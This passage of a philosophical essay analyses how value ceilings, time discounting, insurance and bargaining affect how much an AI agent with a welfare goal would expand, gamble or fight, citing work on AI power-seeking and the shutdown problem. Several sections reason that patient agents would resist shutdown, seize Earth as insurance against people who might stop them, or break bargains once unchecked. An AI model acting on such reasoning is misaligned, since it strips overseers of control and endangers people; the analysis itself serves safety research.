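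The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit while still capping the value of happiness. MacAskill resists this because it brings back fanaticism: a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than near-certain bliss with a minute chance of a large enough number of lives barely worse than nothing. An agent with this goal would also have reason to seek control again, since even after creating every kind of happiness it wanted, it would have reason to watch over every galaxy where somebody might suffer.

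## How time discounting changes reach and haste

Like a ceiling on value, discounting later welfare can make an agent content with a small region of space, because distant resources take a long time to reach. If a goal gives welfare 1 per cent less weight for each year it lies in the future, welfare a century away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and welfare a thousand years away for about one part in 22,000.

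Without discounting, an agent with a total-welfare goal has almost no reason to hurry. Bostrom's 2003 figures imply that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, so a year's delay loses about a billionth of the attainable value.

### Caring less, or expecting not to be there

Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since money can earn interest and people who expect to be richer later will need each pound less. Neither is a reason to care less about a toothache in 2100 than about one today. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that most philosophers oppose discounting well-being merely because it lies in the future. I think those philosophers are right, but an agent could still have a goal that discounts well-being this way.

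A risk of not surviving can affect choices in the same way as discounting. If there is a constant yearly chance h that everything ends, the expected value of a benefit t years away shrinks by a factor of e^(−ht). An agent with discount rate d who faces this risk therefore makes the same choices as one with rate d + h and no risk. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which models when an AI system would gain from fighting humans, combines discounting and risk in the same way. If γ is the weight of a reward one step later and p is the chance of shutdown at each step, the effective weight is γ(1 − p).

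Extinction risk is a reason to discount future welfare, but unlike a pure preference for earlier welfare, it can end. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Schmidt and Barrett cite, thinks the yearly risk is high enough for us to focus mainly on people in the next few thousand years. If humanity instead has a 20 per cent chance of destroying itself this century and almost none afterwards, every later century loses the same fifth of its expected value, so the risk doesn't make distant galaxies less attractive relative to nearby ones. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why we see no aliens, argues that mature expanding civilisations have probably reduced such risks to a minimum. The discount rates below are therefore pure preferences for earlier welfare.

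### An expanding sphere against a constant rate

Suppose ships leave in every direction at a constant speed v, and settlers make full use of each star soon after they arrive. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) models expanding civilisations in much this way, as growing spheres of fully occupied galaxies. After t years the sphere has radius vt, so its volume, and the resources in use, grow as t³. With a constant discount rate d, the welfare produced in year t contributes an amount proportional to

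t³ × e^(−dt)

In year t, the sphere's volume grows by a fraction 3/t, while discounting reduces value by a constant fraction d each year. The two rates are equal when t = 3/d, and after that each year contributes less than the one before. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the yearly contribution peaks in year 300.

The share of all value that comes after year T is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = dT

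At a discount rate of 1 per cent and T = 1,000, x is 10 and the share is about 1 per cent. Setting out a year later delays the whole stream by a year, which multiplies its value by e^(−d). At 1 per cent, each year of delay therefore reduces the attainable value by about 1 per cent, 50 million times the loss from the expansion of space.

| Discount rate | Year that contributes most | Year by which 99% of value has come | Loss from a year's delay |
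|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1 million | 0.001% |

The same distances come up in work on population growth. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) considers a population that grows at a steady rate by settling space. At 0.87 to 1.23 per cent a year, the edge of the settled region would have to move at the speed of light by the time it was roughly 230 to 330 light years away. Beyond that distance, the region can't grow fast enough to keep up with the population, or with a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate.

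Discounting also reduces the appetite for resources. If stars everywhere were as dense as they are near the Sun, roughly one per 250 cubic light years, every star had the Sun's output and ships travelled at light speed, an agent with a total goal and a 1 per cent annual discount rate would value all the stars it could ever reach about 100,000 times as much as the Sun alone. It would give up a guaranteed Sun for a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting them all, whereas without discounting it would accept a 1 in 10^22 chance. The stars within 1,000 light years would provide 99.7 per cent of the attainable value, so an agent sure of those stars would risk very little to get the rest.

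Stars thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way, and there is almost nothing between galaxies, so distant resources matter even less to a goal that discounts the future.

### How far a ship is worth sending

Suppose a voyage costs one unit of value at departure and yields K units on arrival. A journey of D light years at speed v, measured as a fraction of light speed, takes D/v years. The reward is then worth K × e^(−dD/v) at departure, which exceeds the cost only if

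D < v × ln(K)/d

With K at 10^20, light-speed travel and a discount rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 4,600 light years. At a tenth of light speed, it is 460 light years. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of K, a reward a trillion times larger would extend the light-speed limit only to about 7,400 light years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a voyage there is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 0.002 per cent.

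The agent would send ships up to the limit of 4,600 light years, even though nearly everything it cares about lies within 1,000. It would gain little from the more distant places, but still more than it would give up by using resources to send the ships.

An agent could also get past the limit by travelling in stages. Settlers who arrive in year 4,000 may find another star five light years away, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a five-year trip reduces the reward by only 5 per cent. The original agent agrees that they should go, because a constant rate shrinks the resources the trip uses and the later reward by the same factor. Ships could fill the Milky Way this way, which would take about 500,000 years at a tenth of light speed, according to *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024).

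The agent stops at a gap too wide to be worth crossing in one voyage. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, is about 160,000 light years away. Even at light speed, the trip is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 0.03 per cent, unless stray stars along the way can serve as stepping stones. A moderate discount rate makes an agent unwilling to risk much for distant stars, but its ships may still reach them.

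Waiting follows the same rule as travelling, so a reward K times as large justifies a wait of ln(K)/d years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* proposes that civilisations might be lying dormant until the far future, when a colder universe will let them compute more with the same energy. Its argument allows for some discounting, but only at a minute rate. At 1 per cent, even a 10^30-fold gain justifies a wait of only about 6,900 years, and the universe will hardly cool in that time.

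### When investment stops paying

Very high discount rates can prevent expansion from starting. Ships need factories, and building factories uses resources that could go towards welfare today. If invested resources grow at a rate g, one unit invested for t years becomes e^(gt) units, which are worth e^((g − d)t) units now to an agent with discount rate d. When d is greater than g, investing for any length of time is worse than spending the unit immediately.

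If investments grow by 10 per cent a year, an agent with a 20 per cent discount rate would never save up for a starship, however near the star. When growth is faster, only a higher discount rate would deter the agent. Machines that copied themselves once a year would grow at a continuous rate of 69 per cent, so only a discount rate above 69 per cent would stop the agent from building them. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, the civilisations that act on the largest scales may all have low discount rates, because high rates prevent the necessary projects.

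An agent too impatient to build anything might still want many resources, because it could use any power station or computer that already exists, including those that belong to other people.

### Safety against speed

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that "some degree of time-discounting" would not change his conclusion. This is true of his claim that leaving the stars unused is an enormous loss, because at a discount rate of 1 per cent the stars an agent could reach are still worth about 100,000 Suns.

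The claim that safety matters far more than speed holds only at tiny discount rates. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent increases expected value by 2 per cent, but at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a two-year delay cancels that gain. The same improvement would justify a delay of ten million years only if the discount rate were no more than about two parts in a billion a year.

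To see how quickly patience runs out, suppose a total goal can achieve almost nothing until a risky launch, which either opens up the stars or ends all hope of reaching them. Safety work reduces the risk p by a tenth each year, or at a continuous rate r of 0.105. Launching after t years is worth e^(−dt) × (1 − p), which is greatest when the risk has fallen to

p = d/(d + r)

| Discount rate | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 20% |
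|---|---|---|
| One billionth a year | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 3% | 22% | None |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the agent would launch at once, with a one in five chance of losing everything. Discounting makes an agent with a total goal take more risk and aim for less. Other reasons to hurry, such as rival civilisations that might reach the stars first, would shorten the waits further.

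### Rates that fall with time

People often discount hyperbolically, which means they are very impatient over short periods and much less so over long ones. The usual formula gives welfare t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first.

A hyperbolic discounter never stops wanting more distant resources, because the product t³/(1 + kt) eventually grows roughly as t² and has no peak. The travel limit becomes v × (K − 1)/k, which is about 10^22 light years when K is 10^20, k is 1 per cent a year and ships travel at light speed. The reachable universe extends only 16.5 billion light years, so a hyperbolic agent would go about as far as one that didn't discount.

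It might have trouble getting started, though. Suppose k is 100 per cent a year, and a project loses 10 units of welfare when it starts and gains 15 a year later. Ten years ahead, the agent values the loss at 10/11, or 0.91, and the gain at 15/12, or 1.25, so it plans to go ahead. On the start date, it values the loss at 10 and the gain at only 7.5, so it puts the project off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who balks at cold water, whose behaviour would imply a constant discount rate of about 50 per cent a minute. He suggests that people might postpone a launch of superintelligence indefinitely in the same way. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to commit its later self to the plan.

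Discount rates can also decline on a fixed schedule. If a goal discounts welfare by 3 per cent a year for the next century and not at all after that, the weight on future welfare never falls below about 5 per cent of the weight on present welfare. The agent therefore prefers earlier welfare within the first century, but further delay after that doesn't reduce the value it places on welfare from distant galaxies.

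Uncertainty about the right rate has a similar effect, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the right rate is 1 per cent and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is zero. The expected weight of welfare 1,000 years from now is then about 0.01, and over 99 per cent of that comes from the possibility that the rate is zero. Further into the future, this possibility accounts for nearly all of the weight. Getting the Milky Way for certain is again only as good as about a 1 in 20 billion chance of getting everything.

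But this calculation assumes that a unit of welfare today has the same value whichever rate is right. If the agent treats the whole attainable future as equally important under both rates, the 1 per cent rate largely determines the result. Having every star within 1,000 light years is then as good as a 98.7 per cent chance of having everything. I don't see a neutral way to choose between these scales, and the agent's appetite for resources depends almost entirely on the choice.

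### Calendar time or experienced time

So far the discount rate has applied to calendar years. A digital mind that thinks faster than humans do could instead discount by the time it experiences. For a mind running s times as fast as ours, a rate of d per experienced year is a rate of sd per calendar year.

Shulman and Bostrom think a million-fold speed-up is possible. At that speed, with a discount rate of 1 per cent per experienced year, the 300 experienced years to the peak pass in about two and a half hours, in which light travels roughly as far as Uranus. Even with K at 10^20, the longest worthwhile voyage takes 1.7 days at light speed, far too short to reach the nearest star. At a thousand times human speed, the limit is 4.6 light years, just far enough to reach that star.

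If only experienced time counts, the agent could avoid this limit by switching itself off during a trip to Andromeda, and it would discount nothing for the 2.5 million years it missed. It could also travel close enough to light speed that the trip took only a few years by the ship's own clock. A designer who wanted to keep an agent near home would therefore do better to discount by calendar time.

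Machine learning systems usually discount by step rather than by year. If each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by 1 per cent and a step takes one second, the discounted value of an expanding sphere peaks after about five minutes.

### Discounting the other three goals

The results for the total goal also hold for a prioritarian goal that discounts each life's contribution, because twice the resources still allow twice the value at any given date. A prioritarian may also give less weight to benefits for future people because they will be better off, but that weight depends on their welfare rather than the date.

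It is less clear how to discount an average. One way is to weight each life by e^(−dt) in both the total welfare and the number of lives. If these weights also apply to the past, then at a discount rate of 1% a year, someone who lived a thousand years ago counts 22,000 times as much as someone alive today, and past animals outweigh everything the agent could add. The average goal then becomes linear in discounted resources, like the total goal.

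Giving all past lives a weight of 1 seems less absurd. In the toy model, with a 1 per cent discount rate and 5 × 10^20 past vertebrates at welfare zero, about 100 Suns then provide 99 per cent of the attainable value. If every nearby star shone like the Sun, those within 18 light years would be enough. With a year's delay, this goal loses about two millionths of its attainable value, which is much less than the total goal loses but far more than the one part in 10^21 that the average goal loses without discounting.

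Discounting also removes any reason a person-affecting or average agent might have to store fuel to outlast the Sun. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless life of constant quality is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years, so a second billion years adds almost nothing.

### How discounting can delay a launch

Discounting can make an agent with a person-affecting goal less willing to gamble. In Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the highest acceptable risk without discounting was 97 per cent. At a 3 per cent discount rate, his formula gives about 18 discounted life years for the 40 years without a launch and about 33 for the 1,400 years after a successful one. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44 per cent.

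The best launch date also moves later, provided that a successful launch only makes people live longer. Discounting takes away most of the value of the extra centuries, but an early death in a failed launch still costs people the near future, which keeps nearly all its weight. The launch should then wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + d + r)

This is the undiscounted formula with the discount rate d added to the denominator, so a higher rate lowers the threshold. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a 3 per cent discount rate extends the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

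The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also better, because waiting then postpones the improvement. The table uses Bostrom's formulas for a risk that is now 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Quality of life after launch | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

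Working through the formulas, I find that discounting brings the launch forward whenever later life is better than life now by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

This doesn't depend on the discount rate. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, life after the launch has to be only 1.23 times as good. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, life has to be 3.4 times as good, because slow safety progress leaves the launch very risky for a long time.

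Impatience would give people a reason to launch even if they had almost stopped dying. Suppose the death rate has already dropped to the low level that Bostrom expects after a launch, but launching would still make life twice as good. If the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, people who don't discount the future should wait until it reaches 0.3 per cent, while people who discount at a 3 per cent rate should launch when it reaches 11 per cent.

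### Measuring patience in language models

Researchers have begun to measure time discounting in language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The answers yield an estimate of the discount rate k in the hyperbolic formula, with time measured in days.

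| Who answered | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 |

The models discounted delayed rewards much less than people do, but a k of 0.0016 still cuts the value of a reward a year away by 37 per cent. Giving the two Qwen models the persona of a heroin user raised k by a factor of about 1.6, so the measured rate depends partly on the persona a model is given.

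An agent's reach depends more on the shape of its discount curve than on the curve's starting slope. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, much better than a constant rate. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. If an agent discounted welfare this way over billions of years, discounting would hardly limit its expansion, though that is an enormous extrapolation from choices about money.

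Some models also probably lack a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the size and delay of sums up to about $85. Most models' choices, including those of several reasoning models, didn't follow the pattern that consistent discounting predicts. *Utility Engineering* left models with inconsistent answers out of its main analysis, so its results describe only models with a usable discount curve.

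Models may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model that had chosen between sums of a few cents wrote that it had no preferences of its own. It wrote that it had recognised a classic experiment and estimated a switching point from the discount rates commonly found in people. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't always reliable, but this one is plausible because descriptions of such experiments are common in the text that models learn from.

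*EconEvals* (2025) tests a model's default interest rate separately from its ability to apply a rate it is given. It asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years, and works out the interest rate that best fits their choices. Further trials specify a rate in the prompt to test whether the model can apply it. This is a better design for assistants, which ought to use their users' rates rather than their own. None of these tests measures how much a model cares about welfare at different dates, since an agent that valued welfare equally at all dates would still prefer to receive money early if the money could earn interest.

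### Patience and power

Formal work on AI systems supports a link between patience and the pursuit of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later. At γ = 0 only the next step counts, and at γ = 1 the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. They consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and examine which actions are best under most of them.

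In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. For most assignments of reward, at least one of those other states is better than being dead, so a perfectly patient agent avoids the ghosts. The same argument applies to being shut down. An agent that looks only one step ahead gives no weight to how many options it will have later.

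Turner and colleagues also prove a result about keeping options open that holds at every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for this. In the case of total goals, one argument is that the volume an agent reaches grows cubically as it expands outward, and a patient agent can use every star in that volume.

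Impatience may change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the motive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that impatient agents might accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. An agent with a 5 per cent discount rate has little interest in Andromeda but a strong interest in the Sun, the Earth and any computers within reach.

Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem*, under some fairly weak assumptions, that patience also makes an agent willing to give up more to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent gets one unit of value per step and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step. With γ at 0.99, its expected total is about 50, and removing the risk of shutdown would raise it to 100. With γ at 0.5, removing the risk would raise the total by only 1 per cent.

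Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove a similar result about trained systems in unfamiliar situations, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Whenever shutting down is best under a reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down no longer best, provided the agent discounts little enough. If training leaves the original function and all its swapped versions equally likely, an agent that can return to many states will probably resist shutdown.

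Thorstad rejects that assumption because training shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. This is a good objection to predicting that trained systems will resist shutdown, but it doesn't change the calculation for an agent whose goal we already know. If that goal is total welfare and the agent expects to produce more of it than its replacement would, greater patience gives it more reason to stay switched on.

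## Insurance, mixed goals and shared resources

An agent whose goal takes few resources may still try to get many more, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded or that its success will last. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the example of an AI system that has to produce a million paperclips. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, he writes that a reasonable AI system "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed. Counting the paperclips again therefore has a slightly higher expected value than stopping, and so does building better counting equipment. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the book, describes the same result with a target of ten paperclips.

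Welfare goals provide better reasons for insurance than a wish to recount does. Suppose a person-affecting agent in the toy model has given 8 billion people 199 units of resources each, enough to bring them to 99 per cent of the welfare ceiling. They all depend on one power supply, which has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and killing them. Adding a second, independent supply would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, a third would cut it to 1 in a million, and having ten would cut it to 1 in 10^20. Ten supplies would use about 40 trillionths of the Sun's output. Insurance against independent accidents therefore adds very little to the goal's appetite for resources.

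Insurance against other agents can require far more resources, because an adequate defence depends on the attacker's resources rather than the defender's needs. An agent that could keep everyone happy on a tiny fraction of one star's output might still want a hundred galaxies if a rival had a hundred.

A designer might try to prevent endless checking by building an agent that settles for "good enough". *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that gets one point per paperclip and stops once its expected score reaches nine, so being 90 per cent sure of having made ten is enough. If the agent can rewrite its own program, it can easily reach this target by turning itself into a maximiser, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Deadlines might work better, because an agent that has to make its paperclips by noon gains nothing by counting them afterwards. But this remedy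 is less suited to welfare goals, because people still need food and shelter after any deadline.

### How much a contented agent should risk

A nearly satisfied agent also has a strong reason for caution, because it has a lot to lose and little to gain. Suppose it has a fraction q of the maximum value its goal could achieve, and can gamble that for the full amount, with a chance x of ruin, meaning it ends up with nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 1 − x and declining it leaves the agent with q, so it should accept only if x is less than 1 − q. At 99.9 per cent of the maximum, it should accept at most a one in a thousand chance of ruin. By the same rule, an agent with a total goal and one galaxy out of 20 billion should accept near-certain ruin for a slim chance of getting the rest. As Forethought points out, someone could rank outcomes this way and still follow a separate rule against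 taking such gambles.

The 1 − q rule assumes that the agent is sure of keeping what it has. If it would keep its resources only with probability s, staying put is worth qs, and it should accept any risk below 1 − qs. (This assumes that winning the gamble would make it secure.)

| Share of attainable value | Chance of keeping it by staying put | Largest acceptable risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Certain | 0.1% |
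| 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| One galaxy of 20 billion, total goal | Certain | All but 1 in 20 billion |

An agent that needs very few resources but has a 50% chance of losing them should be about as willing to gamble as one that is only half satisfied. Guaranteeing those resources might make the agent much more peaceful, while offering it more would have little effect.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests something similar for AI systems that nobody can make reliably safe. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to meet, and could credibly commit to making cooperation almost as good for the system as successful aggression. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training systems to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. *The case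 for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* focuses on desires that systems might have anyway and that developers could easily satisfy with few resources, such as wanting a high score from a grader.

These proposals work only if rebellion is risky. Forethought accepts that its own won't restrain a system that is almost certain to win, and *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that satiation stops being a solution once systems are vastly more powerful than humanity. This follows from the 1 − q rule, under which even an agent at 99.9999 per cent of its ceiling would gamble for the rest if the risk of ruin were one in a billion.

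A contented agent would therefore expand for insurance when expansion is safe and takes few resources, but hold back when others would contest it. It would send an uncrewed ship to an empty star system if that took nothing from its people and made them even slightly safer. It wouldn't attack a neighbour that had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying it, unless staying put was about as dangerous. It could also keep the peace for a century and then start a war because its weapons had improved, even though its goal hadn't changed.

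### When part of a goal never saturates

An agent may care about existing people and also see some value in creating new ones. Suppose its goal is

V = w × L + (1 − w) × S

where L is the share of the reachable universe it uses to create good lives, S is how close existing people are to their welfare ceiling, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Once S is almost 1, more resources can barely raise it, and the agent can increase V only by increasing L. This is true whether w is a half or a trillionth, because rescaling the remaining gains doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

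*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who needs only so much oxygen but also likes making the world better. That person will keep improving the world as long as they see easy ways to do it, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. The page concludes that an AI system with many modest desires and one boundless one will prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources.

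An agent can prefer to have more resources without being willing to risk much for them. Consider an agent that gives weight w to a goal that more resources would advance, and the remaining weight to the welfare of existing people, who are already fully satisfied. If it can gamble their welfare for the whole universe, staying put is worth about 1 − w, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the largest acceptable risk of losing is about w. With w at one in a million, the agent would take every galaxy it could get safely, but it wouldn't accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything.

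People's spending might change in a similar way as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that self-interested wants are usually satisfied faster than altruistic ones, so a sufficiently rich person with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it. Billionaires don't behave like this yet. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion. Perhaps they aren't rich enough, but selfish desires can also be boundless. Somebody might want to collect galaxies, or to have more monuments than a rival.

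### Putting rival views on one scale

The weight w means very little without a scale for comparing the two parts of the goal. With equal weights, the formula above counts using the whole universe for new lives as much as fully satisfying everyone now alive. If the agent instead added up units of welfare, and counted each unit a million times as much when it went to an existing person, then in the toy model it would give each existing person about 3,400 units of resources. Together, the 8 billion existing people would use one 15-billionth of the Sun's output, and everything else would go to new minds.

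The agent would also gamble all of existing people's welfare for a 1 in 10^27 chance of getting all the reachable starlight, because the starlight could support so many new minds. The arrangement is therefore less generous to existing people than it might look. On the first scale, with new lives weighted at one in a million, the agent would require a 99.9999 per cent chance before taking the same gamble.

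Someone who is unsure which moral view is right faces the same difficulty. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill divide their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. One puts no limit on value in either direction, another limits only how good things can get, and a third limits both how good and how bad they can get. The choice is between two options:

- The safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
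- The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia.

The simplest scale makes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future the same on all three views. Another compares the views in pairs and gives them the same units wherever they seem to value outcomes the same way. For example, the two views that put no limit on harm treat suffering alike, and the two that put a ceiling on good treat happy futures alike.

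The table applies both scales to the essay's illustrative values, with the dystopia as the worst feasible future. On the view that limits only how good a future can be, the dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good, and extinction scores zero.

| Scale | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same units where views agree | 167 | 1,667 |

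The ambitious option is far worse than extinction on the first scale and ten times as good as the safe option on the second. On a third scale, where each view has the same spread of values across possible outcomes, the safe option is slightly better. The three views and their probabilities are the same on all three scales, so the choice of scale alone reverses the recommendation.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, anyone who learned that should have cut the weight they gave the unlimited view by a factor of more than a billion in choices about futures of a known size, which seems absurd. The same objection applies to the cautious version of the mixed goal, since it measures new lives as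 a share of the universe.

They conclude that the unlimited view should probably count for more than the other two when every option is better than extinction. But they also mention the reply that someone who held this view, if able to choose where it had influence, would choose worlds where agents could create far more value than in ours, so perhaps it should have little influence here. They call such comparisons "very thorny", and it is hard to see how anyone could choose a scale without already having a view about how much the galaxies matter.

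### One galaxy in 20 billion

Two agents with different goals can bargain without a common scale, because each only has to prefer the bargain to what it would get otherwise. If one has a total goal and the other a person-affecting goal, they can both get nearly everything they want. Reserving the Milky Way for existing people reduces the value achievable under the total goal by one part in 20 billion, about as much as a three-month delay in expanding.

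*Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar deal, in which most of society turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a small group of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. The essay compares such trades to a millionaire buying up Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth because most owners would rather have the money. Likewise, people who want resources soon could trade distant galaxies for resources available sooner. Superintelligence might also make contracts unbreakable and negotiations much easier.

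Since a small share of resources would nearly satisfy several moral views, Forethought thinks we should try to provide that share while we remain unsure which view is right. It expects much smaller gains from trade between two linear goals, because every additional galaxy adds value under both and each probably has its own very specific best use for them.

In the toy model, though, some linear goals conflict only slightly. A total-view agent would give each mind 2.41 units of resources, and a prioritarian agent using square roots would give each mind 1.62. If the prioritarian agent controlled everything, the total goal would still reach 85 per cent of its attainable value. If the total-view agent did, the prioritarian goal would reach 89 per cent. If they agreed on two units per mind, the total and prioritarian goals would reach 97 and 96 per cent respectively. Forethought's pessimism is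 more convincing if the best uses of matter are far better than the next best.

A reserve can't satisfy an agent that cares about what happens outside it. Suppose an average-welfare agent controls the Milky Way and a total-view agent fills the other galaxies with minds at welfare 4.14. Average welfare across all the galaxies is then about 4.14, however happy the people in the Milky Way are. Raising the average to 9 would take 19 units per mind, which would reduce the value achieved under the total goal by 72 per cent. An agent that counts miserable new lives as a loss also has reason to care about every galaxy. The bargain works best with a person-affecting goal that ignores all new lives.

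### Who gets the nearest stars

Agents that could share the universe may still fight over the solar system. Existing people need resources within their lifetimes, and only the solar system can provide those resources that soon. A total-view agent needs some of the same sunlight, metal and factories to build its first ships.

The fight could also determine who gets everything else. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the first periods of settlement will capture essentially all the resources we will ever have access to. A promise of 20 billion galaxies would therefore be worth little to an agent if someone else controlled all the launch sites.

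Without discounting, the total-view agent could start with a few asteroids and leave the Earth alone, because it would lose very little by starting more slowly. Its main reason to seize the Earth would be insurance against people who might later stop it.

With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it would object to the terms of the deal itself. Nearly all the value it could attain lies within about 1,000 light years, so it would lose almost everything by giving up the Milky Way. It would lose about one part in 100,000 if the deal reserved only the Sun.

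The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought notes that many people bargaining today might get most of what they want from limited amounts of certain goods. Once they are very rich, their remaining desires are likely to be boundless, so a small share would no longer satisfy them.

### Threats

If people can bargain, they can also extort. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

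Even a few threats, if carried out, could ruin the future. Suppose agents spend 1 per cent of all resources on causing as much harm as possible. If harm and good count equally, this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If harm counts 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing, because 99 units of good can't make up for 100 units of harm.

An easily satisfied agent is an attractive target for extortion. Because it hardly needs a galaxy, it would sell one cheaply, but it would also give one away to avoid a small risk to the people it cares about. A rival might therefore find it cheaper to threaten the agent than to pay it. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

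Laws against threats could help, but it is hard to say what they should forbid. For example, Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if that distresses her. Forethought says that it hasn't looked into threats closely and that there is little public research on them, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

### When nobody can defend the reserve

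A total-view agent has a reason to keep the bargain only while breaking it would cause or risk a loss. If the agent holds every galaxy except ours, then under the 1 − q rule, it should attack when its chance of losing everything is below 1 in 20 billion. An agent with unchecked power has no chance of losing everything, so under this rule it should attack.

The Milky Way's share of the starlight is tiny, but the agent still gains by taking it. In the toy model, that share could support minds with a total welfare of about 3 × 10^33, compared with at most 8 × 10^10 for the 8 billion people the agent would displace. Haggstrom objected to Bostrom's proposed reserve because having the other galaxies gives the agent no reason to be generous with this one.

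The reserve would be safe only if its inhabitants could enforce the bargain even after the agent had become much stronger than they were, or if the agent cared about something besides total welfare, such as keeping its promises. Giving existing people a separate weight in the agent's goal would protect them, but not the whole reserve. If the formula for V gave them a weight of only one in 10^24, the agent would still leave each of them about 100,000 units of resources, which together would be two billionths of the Sun's output. It would use the rest of the galaxy to create new minds.
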